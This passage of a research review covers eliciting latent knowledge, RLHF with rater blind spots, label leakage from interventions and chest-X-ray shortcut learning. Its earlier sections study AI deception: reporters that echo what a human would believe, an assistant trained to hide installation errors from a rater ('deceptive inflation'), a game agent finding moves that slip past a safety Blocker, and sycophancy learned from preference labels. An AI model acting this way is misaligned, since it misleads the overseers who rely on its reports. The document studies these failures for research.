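Christiano and colleagues consider several ways around this. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks, a reporter that simulates that observer will now lose points. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, will not lose points, even though it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

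The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, so its answers vary without becoming more honest.

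These are worst-case arguments, in which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. Christiano and colleagues don't say which reporter would usually result from training. They also consider label mistakes the more manageable part of the problem, because developers could train only on questions that people answer with great confidence. Preference labels fall far short of that standard, as the low agreement in Wu's experiment suggests, so the case with mistakes is the one that applies to today's reward models.

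Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call a system honest if it reports what it considers most probable. They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" system will report what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that does this. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty without making a mistake. The labels don't determine whether the model will report the truth or the engineer's judgment when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

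The first theorem applies only to robustly capable systems, which make the best possible choice by the training objective under any change of circumstances. No real model does that. The second theorem shows only what may happen, and it covers training methods that don't select among equally capable systems. A method that examined a model's internal workings might do so.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. The paper suggests that models are most likely to learn simple, systematic errors such as sycophancy, because a simple rule explains many labels.

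The researchers also tried telling the model during training how unreliable each piece of feedback was. A small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and the training reward partly favoured agreement with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers then described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description that never appeared in training, false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked in six of nine runs. The experiment depended on knowing exactly how biased each reward was, which a developer with real raters would have to estimate.

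### What if the rater sees only part of what happened?

A careful rater with no bad habits can still reward the wrong behaviour. ChatGPT's users, for example, rate its answers without seeing everything it read online. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such raters.

In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log of messages. After installing the first, the assistant can skip the second, try to install it, or try with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece of software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the error.

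The following numbers are invented. An attempt succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6 points to the user. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error −7, and skipping 0. A trusting rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the missing message seems worth 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 80%, so the missing message seems worth −5.6.

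| What the assistant does | Real average value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the second installation | 0 | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −0.5 | 2.65 | 0.2 |

Training on the trusting rater's labels teaches the assistant to hide errors, the worst of the three options. With these numbers, showing errors looks like the best option only when the rater's suspicion exceeds about 71%. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

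A rater who is too suspicious can cause a different problem. In a second example, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so the rater suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long report that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and the hiding of errors "deceptive inflation". They proved that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, any inferior behaviour that training selects over the best one must involve at least one of these faults.

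These examples complicate the view that the preference is the target. The trusting rater preferred the clean log, but only because they took it as a sign that nothing had gone wrong. A developer who wants to satisfy preferences still has to decide whether those preferences are about the log or the installation.

One response is to work out what the rater believed and interpret the label accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. Training with exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four, though they attribute one success to luck. Some information still never reaches the labels. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so comparing logs can't show how much the rater would mind that.

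Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They cite an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because it seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what these people believed can count their approval in favour of holding the ball. Lang and Forré give conditions under which feedback corrected in this way fully determines what the rater values. Their work is theoretical, and they have only a preliminary proposal for estimating real people's beliefs.

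### Labels that follow an earlier act

Some training data for AI systems are closer to the medical cases, because someone had already acted before the label existed. Human takeovers produce such data, for example when a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched programs learn to play Atari video games and blocked any move that was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The researchers stored each move with a label for whether the person had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, they trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over. Here C is whether the move is catastrophic, and Y records only whether the person intervened. Unlike Reddit's moderators, the person watched every frame, but could still mislabel some moves if tired or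 slow.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in two simple games. In the third, Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but the game-playing program could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. After 16 million frames, it found a place at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to stop it from dying. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Some of that improvement may have come from the retraining, but the size of the drop suggests the labels were a large part of the problem. The researchers could correct the labels because anyone can see whether Road Runner dies.

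The label in this case records an intervention, as it does with chest drains. The difference is that the game-playing program kept trying moves until some got past the Blocker, whereas a lung does nothing to get past a classifier. RLHF similarly finds answers that a reward model overrates.

Takeovers also have the same timing problem as sepsis labels, because a person takes over when they notice the danger, which may be some time after it began. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a robot training method that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward. If the operator reacted slowly, the penalty would arrive late and could fall on the wrong action. Using crashes as the label instead would bring back the asthma problem, since the most dangerous situations would look safe if a human always took over in time.

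Edited answers could create almost exactly the same problem as the chest drain. Suppose a company's staff correct a chatbot's drafts before sending them to customers, and a developer records each edited version as preferred to its draft. In 1,000 such pairs, the staff fixed a factual error in 600 and changed American spelling to British in all 1,000. A reward model can pick the preferred answer every time from its spelling, but factual accuracy would identify it in only 600 pairs. The spelling is a trace of the edit, as the tube is a trace of the treatment. When the reward model later compares two unedited drafts, that trace is missing, and the score is little help in telling which draft is accurate. That would be treatment leakage in the strict sense. How often it happens depends on how consistently editors leave such traces.

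In a third arrangement, a developer saves time by first showing raters a model's suggested label, then asking them to confirm or change it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 quotations, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

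Labels from the group that worked without suggestions included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed. When other annotators saw GPT-4's proposals first, their labels included 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed the proposals. The number of quotations for one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although the annotators who saw them also had an extra question to answer.

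These themes are a matter of interpretation, so the shift doesn't prove that the labels became worse. GPT-4 may have identified themes that people had overlooked. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is a better test of harm because it looks separately at cases where the model was wrong. In those cases, raters who saw the model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than raters without help. Showing raters two model outputs with opposing judgements seemed to reduce the problem.

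In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed tables that an AI had already filled in. They left more errors in place when they had to make the extra effort of supplying a correction for every entry they marked as wrong. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors than sceptics.

A model trained on labels from people who saw an earlier model's suggestions partly learns to reproduce the suggestions those people accepted. Testing against such labels has the same weakness. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's suggestions against labels from people who hadn't seen them, the average F1 was 0.47. The same suggestions scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them.

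## How can one tell that a model has learned the intervention?

An ordinary held-out test can't show whether a model has learned the intervention, so researchers use several other tests. One is rarely enough, because each can give a false positive.

### Comparing cases with and without the intervention

The most direct test, used in the chest-drain audit, is to calculate separate AUROCs for positive cases with and without the intervention. The main difficulty is choosing the negative cases, though untreated positive cases may also be harder to detect.

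| | Collapsed lung | No collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 3 | 2 |
| No drain | 1 | 0 |

Comparing only within each row gives an AUROC of 1 in both rows, even though the detector ranks every patient with an untreated collapse below every recovered patient who still has a drain. To expose this, the researcher has to compare both groups of positives with the same negatives, including some with drains. Ideally, the negatives also resemble the positives in other ways, such as age and whether the patient was lying in bed.

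This affects how to interpret the MedCLIP results that Pedersen and colleagues published in August 2026. MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without and 0.839 overall. If the two groups had shared negatives, the overall value would be the weighted average of the two, about 0.830. The researchers therefore probably compared each group with its own negatives, as in the rows above, so the small gap is weak evidence of whether MedCLIP uses drains.

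The drain labels are also a problem. In Cheplygina and colleagues' NEATX dataset, two people without medical training marked drains in 3,543 of the NIH images. A drain detector trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.9 against a radiologist's labels, so the annotators did well, but they had marked only images labelled as pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on NEATX and used it to label the images not labelled as pneumothorax, and Pedersen's group reused those drain labels.

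Pedersen and colleagues report inspecting five images by eye and finding drains in three that the software had labelled "no drain". The five appear to be a selection of striking errors (the other two are a blank grey picture and an X-ray of a skull), so three in five is not an estimate of the error rate. The software may also report drains that are absent. It had learned from patients with pneumothorax, among whom drains are common, and it reported drains in 46% of the test images without pneumothorax.

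Such errors alone can create a gap. With correct labels and separate negatives, a detector that responds only to drains has an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups. If a tenth of the "no drain" negatives actually have drains, its AUROC for untreated patients falls to 0.45.

A model can also show no gap because it can't detect the condition at all. Sourget and colleagues state in their summary that all six of their models did better on images with drains, but in their detailed results CXR-CLIP is an exception. On another collection, that model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.45, no better than guessing, so its performance had little room to drop on images without drains.

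### Removing human actions, or using nothing else

With time-stamped records, a researcher can discard everything after the first human action and score the model on what remains. A large drop in the score suggests that the model relied on those actions. The sepsis studies showed two limits of this test. An earlier cut-off makes prediction harder for any model, and the cut removes almost nothing if time zero is the first order. The times in the records can also be wrong. If a doctor starts treatment at 14:00 in an emergency and a nurse enters the order at 14:40, a cut at 14:40 keeps forty minutes of blood pressure readings that the treatment may have changed.

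The opposite approach is to train a second model on human actions alone. If the full model barely outperforms it, the full model may have learned little beyond those actions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' billing model was one example. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model for chest X-rays, which used no images, only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff often choose the direction according to whether the patient can stand, so it partly reflects their judgement. The model had an AUROC of 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Age and sex probably account for some of that performance, so this isn't a pure test of human actions.

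As with the billing records, a small difference between the two scores doesn't prove that the full model relies on human actions. The full model's AUROC among patients for whom staff had taken the same actions is more informative. A value of 0.75 would show that the model adds something to the staff's judgement. A value near 0.5 would suggest that it doesn't, although the staff might have judged so well that there was little left to add.

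### Editing the image

Researchers can repeat the ruler experiment on X-rays by using image-editing software to change one thing and checking whether the detector's output changes. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the pneumothorax from X-rays and kept the drain used to treat it. They used CANDID-PTX, a collection in which only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. Its test set had 16 such images, and editing produced more than 600.

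The editing software had learned from hospital X-rays, so it too associated drains with collapsed lungs. When prompted to remove the collapse, an earlier editor sometimes removed the drain as well. RadEdit prevents this with two outlines, one around the area to change and one around the drain, which has to stay.

| Detector | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images (drain, no collapse) |
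|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on another collection, also to outline collapses and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

No edited image should show a collapse, so the first detector was wrong about 82% of them. The second detector classified most of the same images correctly, which suggests that the first detector's errors were not caused by signs of disease that the editing failed to remove.

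The second detector's 12-point fall is harder to explain. *RadEdit* attributes it to a remaining weakness in the detector, but bad edits could account for it. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that readers who didn't know which software had made each edit judged 197 of 240 RadEdit images valid, or 82.1%. If the other 18% still showed the disease, even a perfect detector would score about 82%. The comparison is loose, since the readers saw different images and *RadEdit*'s test had already excluded edits that another model rated poorly. But errors on that scale could not explain the first detector's fall.

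Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, edited chest X-rays to change only the suspected shortcut, the direction of the beam. They trained ten detectors of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on data in which the direction was linked to the disease to different degrees. Editing the direction changed 11% of the detector's answers when there was no artificial link and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it would not have exposed the problem.

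The 11% matters too, because an edit can change a detector's answer by altering something other than the target, so a researcher needs a figure for a detector without the suspected fault before treating any change as evidence. Xing and colleagues also added medical devices to X-rays and removed them, which is closer to the chest-drain problem. A separate classifier detected the intended change in only 73% of cases.

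In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added diseases, rather than treatments, to normal X-rays. Two readers each examined 400 edited images and judged 93% of the 800 realistic. For the six diseases the researchers kept, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The readers saw no unedited images for comparison, which may have made their judgments more generous.

Adding one disease to an image raised four existing models' predictions for diseases that had not been added. For example, adding a lung mass raised one model's predictions for the other diseases by between 20 and 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another. However, the editing software also tended to enlarge the heart. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other requested diseases, and in 92% of images for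 fluid in the lungs, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was often right. Editing software that added drains could similarly add some trapped air along with the tube.

### Hiding the place where the disease lies

If a detector still works when the diseased part of the image is missing, it must be using something else. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues tested this on five conditions in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. They trained models on whole images, then blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs. For every condition, the models did better without the lungs than with only the lungs.

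Models trained on images with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each condition. A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at images with the lungs hidden and found only two of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

There are three innocent explanations to rule out:

- The disease may extend beyond the hidden area. Fluid around the lung can lie outside the outline, and so can the heart.
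- An image showing only the lungs is mostly black and looks unlike anything in the training data, so a detector may fail on it even if it normally uses the lungs. In this study, the network's internal representations of such images were further from those of whole images than the representations of images without lungs were.
- The shape of the hidden area can reveal the answer. In a parallel experiment on photographs of the eye, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for only one of the two groups, patients with or without glaucoma. A model trained on that area then separated the groups perfectly.

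If a model still detects the disease when the diseased region is hidden, it is using something outside that region, but the test doesn't show what. The test is also poorly suited to chest drains, which often cross the lung in the image. Blacking out the lung hides part of the drain along with the disease, so a detector that relied on drains might fail to detect the disease and wrongly appear not to rely on them.

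### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers that one layer of a network computes. If a probe can use those numbers to tell whether an X-ray shows a drain, the network has recorded that information but may not be using it. In Sourget's 2025 study of six models, a probe could recover patients' sex from every model with an AUROC of at least 0.86, but the study warns that this doesn't show that the models use sex to diagnose disease.

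*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents from what it relies on. To test reliance, a researcher changes the model's internal numbers in the direction that corresponds to a drain and measures how much the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the researcher may have picked the wrong direction. In an experiment on photographs of birds, the direction that a trained probe used to detect the background was not the best one for removing the background's influence.

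Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to the part of MedCLIP that processes images, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end, and left the network unchanged. They trained each probe to predict the disease rather than the drain, then measured its confidence as how far its predicted probability was from 0.5.

Boland and colleagues had planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that a small red square affected the late layers of a network, while faint noise across the whole image affected the early layers. Pedersen and colleagues followed this work and expected a drain to affect the late layers, because it is a distinct object like the square.

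For the first 13 blocks, confidence stayed low for patients with and without drains. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax but stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains. The researchers took this as a sign that MedCLIP uses drains.

The evidence is weak because a collapsed lung is also a distinct object, so a network that recognised it properly might become confident in the same late layers. The measure also gives the same confidence whether the probe puts the chance of disease at 30% or 70%. For a patient who has a drain but no pneumothorax, only the 70% figure would suggest that the drain had misled the probe.

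Two further comparisons, on PadChest images from different scanners, were no more decisive. For enlarged hearts, the AUROC was 0.905, and confidence changed similarly for both scanners. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.875 and confidence rose early, which might reflect scanner noise. But the test set had only 82 cases, four of them from one scanner, which also printed an "R" on its images. The probabilities were poorly calibrated in all three experiments.

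### Searching for groups that nobody has labelled

All these tests start with a suspected intervention or a known location. Another approach is to have software group the cases, then examine the groups where the model does unusually badly or well. The clustering in the original drain audit worked this way.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) grouped chest X-rays by the network's internal representation of them. Their method recovered the known problem with drains and suggested a new one in detectors of atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung fails to fill with air. The researchers noticed heart monitor cables when they looked at images from the best- and worst-performing groups.

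| Share of 100 images showing cables | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The model did well when the cables and the disease appeared together and badly when they didn't, as one would expect if it treated cables as a sign of disease. But other differences between the groups, such as additional illnesses, could produce the same pattern, so the next step is to test the suspected cue directly. Olesen and colleagues did this for drains, which they tested as a possible cause of a previously unexplained gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. After they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

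In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divided X-rays into 15 groups without using the correct answers or any information about the patients. A detector of enlarged hearts was about 90% accurate in most groups but less than 60% accurate in some. Their method doesn't identify what the images in a group have in common.

A group with low accuracy may contain nothing of interest to identify. The software groups images partly by the detector's output, so it can put together the cases the detector is unsure about, and accuracy among those is bound to be low. In a similar test on skin lesions, one group had 721 harmless lesions, 17 cancers and an accuracy of 5%. The detector must have called nearly all the harmless lesions cancer, so the group consists largely of false alarms, but it doesn't show what caused them.

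CAPRA, a method described in *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), produces groups that are easier to interpret. It estimates named characteristics from each image, such as the patient's age or the type of view, and then reports the errors for each. It corrects the estimates using a small labelled set, and in a test on eye images most of the benefit came from labelling between 2% and 5% of the data. However, somebody has to name the characteristics first. For chest X-rays they were age, sex, front or side view, and beam direction. Drains were not on the list, so CAPRA could not have reported them as the cause of a problem.

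A language model may be able to name what an X-ray model has learned besides the disease. Fel and colleagues separated an X-ray model's internal representation into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best distinguished patients with pneumothorax from those without. They showed these to Claude Opus 5.5, with no drain labels, and asked which marked something other than evidence of the disease. It gave 38 a high score, including features for drains, heart-monitor cables, printed text and the edges of the image.

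This was an easy case because every patient with pneumothorax in the training images had a chest drain and no other patient did. The instructions also told Claude to look for medical equipment, and Claude had probably read about chest drains, which are a well-known problem. A harder test would use an intervention that nobody has written about.

### Changing one feature of an answer

For a reward model, the equivalent of editing an X-ray is to compare pairs of answers that differ as little as possible except in the suspected feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. If the model consistently scores one version higher, the feature affects its scores.

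In the chatbot example from the previous section, a developer could take drafts that no editor has touched and change only the American spellings to British ones. If the scores rise, the reward model has learned to recognise the editors' work. Most other changes are harder to isolate than spelling, because making an answer longer usually adds information or repetition, and removing flattery can make it sound cold. The developer also needs people to compare the original and altered drafts, because a preference that they share and would defend, perhaps for clear lists, isn't a fault.

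Searching the preference labels before training may not reveal the habit a model will learn from them. Fel and colleagues tried this with the data used to train OLMo 3, which becomes more sycophantic during preference training. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly.

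One proposed explanation is that most of the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model that is far less sycophantic. Training on the differences between these answers may teach the large model's general tendencies, even if no single answer looks sycophantic. If so, developers have to test the trained model as well as read its training data.

### Which tests need a suspect, and what a silent trial adds

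Someone has to think of the intervention before they can split cases by it, discard data recorded after it, build a rival model from it, edit it or write pairs of answers that differ in it. A probe for drains also needs images labelled for drains. Hiding part of an image only requires knowing where the disease is. Searches for unlabelled groups can begin before anyone suspects a particular intervention, but a person or a language model still has to recognise what the cases in a group have in common.

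Researchers can also run a silent trial without suspecting anything specific beforehand. The model runs on new cases as they arrive, but staff don't see its output, and researchers later compare its predictions with what happened. Dutta and colleagues hid the scores of Epic's second sepsis model from clinicians in this way.

The main advantage of a live trial is that the model can use only information that exists when it makes its prediction. In stored records, a blood test may be stamped 08:00, when a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported the result at 10:00. A retrospective test can then give the model the result two hours early. Staff may also correct a diagnosis days later and overwrite the original entry. A researcher looking for leakage in stored data has to think of each of these problems, but a live trial avoids them automatically.

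The trial can also take place at the point where the hospital plans to use the model. For a model meant to find unnoticed collapsed lungs, researchers can run it on every patient's first X-ray in the emergency department. Few of those patients will have a drain, and other traces of treatment that nobody has thought to label will also be rare. A retrospective test set assembled from confirmed diagnoses may contain few patients who haven't been treated yet. Because nobody sees the predictions during the trial, they can't prompt treatments that would change the outcomes or complete a sepsis label.

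A silent trial does not correct the labels, so when the model detects an illness that every doctor missed, the detection still counts as a false alarm. Experts therefore need to review the model's unexplained alarms, along with a random sample of the cases that both the model and the staff cleared.

Such trials are also slow when the condition is rare. If 1 in 200 first X-rays shows a collapsed lung, 10,000 of them will contain about 50 cases. A detector that finds 40 of those 50 has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%.

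## Which changes to data and training help?

A developer whose model depends on chest drains can collect better data or change how the model learns from existing data. Better data usually solves more of the problem, but it costs more, and some of the most useful data would be unethical to collect.

### Collecting data before anyone acts

If an intervention leaves a trace in the inputs, the simplest remedy is to use only inputs recorded before the trace appears. For a sepsis model, the developer would train only on what the record contained before the first order for a culture, antibiotics, fluids or lactate. This loses information, because the record contains much less at that point than when the patient meets the criteria for sepsis.

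The developer also has to choose where to end the records of patients who never had such an order. If those records run to discharge, a model can learn that short records mean sepsis. To avoid this, the developer can pair each sepsis patient with a patient without sepsis and cut both records after the same number of hours in hospital.

For X-rays, the equivalent is to use only images taken before treatment. According to Pedersen's group, removing the positive images that show a drain would leave 973 of the 2,665 positives in the official NIH test set. The developer also has to remove the negative images that show a drain, or the model may learn that a drain means a healthy lung.

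Cutting off the inputs doesn't change the label, so it can't repair a definition like Sepsis-3.

### Labels that don't depend on care

When the intervention defines the label, the developer needs a way to check for the condition that doesn't rely on what the staff did. For sepsis, specialists could read each record with the treatment orders hidden and judge when the illness began. Reviewing all 198,494 hospital visits in the study by Dutta and colleagues would take about 33,000 hours at ten minutes each, so a developer could realistically relabel only a small part of them. Even with the orders hidden, the record would still partly reflect what the staff did, because a test result appears only if somebody ordered the test.

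A CT scan can show small lung collapses that an X-ray misses. But it exposes the patient to more radiation, which is hard to justify if the only purpose is to improve a label.

Labeling a random sample of the cases nobody acted on helps with selective labels. In the earlier moderation example, 964 of 1,000 posts stayed up, and 64 of those broke the rules. If moderators reviewed 200 of the 964 at random, they would expect to find about 13 violations, a rate of 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. That sample would be enough to show that many violations are missing from the removal records, but 13 examples are too few to train a classifier.

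Moderators can find more violations by reviewing suspicious posts more often, as long as they record each post's chance of selection. A post that had a one in ten chance then counts as ten posts, and one that had a one in two chance counts as two.

This takes up moderators' time and exposes them to more abuse, but is otherwise fairly harmless. The equivalent in a bail court would be to release a random sample of the defendants the judge would have jailed and see whether they reoffend. In a hospital, it could mean taking blood from patients nobody suspects are ill, which would need their consent.

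Recording interventions in separate fields also helps. A platform that logs "reviewed and kept" separately from "never reviewed" can stop treating unread posts as acceptable. A field for chest drains lets a developer test patients with and without drains separately, and several of the training methods below need it. Such fields don't always require experts to fill in, since two people without medical training marked the drains in NEATX. But the fields record what the staff did and not why, and someone has to think of an intervention before it can be given a field. Detailed logs could also be used to monitor individual doctors or moderators.

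### Keeping some patients outside the model's influence

Liley and colleagues propose retraining a model on a holdout set, a group of patients whose care the model doesn't influence. This avoids retraining the model on outcomes it helped to produce.

In the earlier example of an alarm for dangerously low blood pressure, the retrained model learned a risk of 13% and stopped sounding the alarm. A model retrained on the holdout set would still learn 40%, the risk without early treatment.

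Patients in the holdout set face a higher risk. If 1,000 patients would set off the alarm and the hospital holds out 100, about 40 of those 100 will develop dangerously low blood pressure instead of 13. A smaller holdout set would lead to fewer extra cases but a less precise estimate of the risk. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, and with 25 it runs from about 21% to 59%.

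A randomly chosen holdout set is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps, because it also serves as the control group of a trial. Once a trial has shown a large benefit, withholding the alarm just to keep the model accurate is much harder to defend.

Doctors still treat the patients in the holdout set as they think best, so the records show the risk under usual care without the model, which differs from the risk without treatment.

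### Marking the disease in the image

The label "pneumothorax" doesn't show where the collapse is, so a network can reduce its error using any part of the image that predicts the label. If an expert outlines the trapped air, training can also penalise the network for locating the collapse in the wrong place, and finding the chest drain doesn't help much with locating the collapse.

*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) tested successive prototypes of a detector on 3,062 X-rays taken at a Munich hospital while patients were lying down. Tubes appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung on one side and 13% of the images without one.

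| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training positives with the air outlined | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, all one-sided collapses | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, collapses with tubes | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC, collapses without tubes | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The gap between patients with and without tubes fell from 0.17 to 0.06, even though the final version had fewer training images. In the hardest comparison, between collapsed lungs without tubes and healthy chests with tubes, the earlier version did no better than guessing, but the final version did significantly better, at least when the lung was more than 1 cm from the chest wall.

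The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The final version's training images also came from more hospitals, and the researchers had dropped the positive labels that software extracted from reports. Either change could have narrowed the gap. The earlier version had outlines for nearly half its positives and still depended heavily on tubes, so outlining only some of the positives may not be enough.

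Marking the disease also has an advantage over labelling drains, because nobody has to suspect beforehand that the model might rely on drains. Rueckel and colleagues argue that outlining the disease should also protect against shortcuts nobody has noticed. This is plausible, but drains were the only shortcut they tested.

Outlining takes expert time, and the expert has to be able to see the disease. Some collapses under 1 cm were too small to outline, and the researchers suggest this is why the final version still favoured tubes in that group. The method also can't be used for a condition like sepsis, which has no single location to outline.

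### Reusing features from another diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tried a cheaper method based on transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another:

1. Train the whole network to detect a related disease, using data in which the shortcut doesn't predict that disease.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Train the last layer to detect the disease of interest, using the data that contain the shortcut.

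The last layer can only combine features that the network learned in the first step. If the shortcut didn't help with the task in that step, the network is less likely to have learned features that detect it.

The researchers used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They built a training set in which age perfectly predicted heart failure, with 63 as the dividing line, and a test set in which age and heart failure were unrelated. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66 on the test set (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). Training on pneumonia before heart failure raised it to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). Both figures are imprecise because the test set had only 111 patients.

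Age isn't an intervention, however. The study's closest equivalent to a chest drain was a pacemaker, and linking pacemakers to heart failure in the training data didn't clearly worsen the results of ordinary training. Only 9% of patients had a pacemaker, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method would work for treatments.

The method also needs a first task without the same shortcut. In a separate experiment, Jabbour and colleagues used image blurring as an artificial shortcut and gradually linked it to pneumonia as well. When the link was strong and the blurring was easy to detect, the method did little better than ordinary training. For chest drains, a developer would need a disease that shows on chest X-rays but isn't associated with drains. Fluid around the lung wouldn't work, for example, because doctors drain that too.

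### Giving rare cases more weight

Suppose a training set contains 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung, 375 of which show a drain, and 500 without a collapse, 125 of which show a drain. A model can classify 75% of the images correctly by detecting drains alone. The rare groups are the 125 images with a collapse but no drain and the 125 with a drain but no collapse. If each image in these groups counts three times, the drain no longer predicts the label by itself, because half the weighted images with drains show a collapse and so do half of those without.

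Reweighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on a few images. For estimating an average, these 1,000 weighted images are about as informative as 750 equally weighted ones. Precision falls much further when a group is very rare. In a collection like CANDID-PTX, where hardly any images show a drain without a collapsed lung, a large network could memorise the few heavily weighted images.

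Worst-group training calculates the error separately for each group and gives more weight to the group with the highest error. Of the two detectors compared earlier, it favours B, which does equally well with or without a drain, whereas training for the best average favours A, which relies on the drain. But if many labels in one group are wrong, that group's error will stay high and worst-group training will keep giving more weight to the faulty labels.

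Both methods normally require the developer to know which training images show a drain. "Just Train Twice" avoids this by training one model, then training a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. If the first model relied on drains, many of its errors will be collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them, but its errors will also include images with wrong labels. Developers usually still need some images with known drain status to choose the method's settings.

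*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) reviews these and similar methods and concludes that they have had only partial success, often lowering overall accuracy while only modestly reducing shortcut use. One such method keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. In the paper's chest-drain experiment, this method had an AUROC of only 0.45 when the drain pointed to the wrong answer.

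### Correcting the scores for the drain

Kina and Petersen propose adjusting the scores after training. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, 75% of patients with drains have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. A well-calibrated model therefore assigns a much higher risk to a patient with a drain, based on the drain alone. Their method recalibrates each group's scores as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both.

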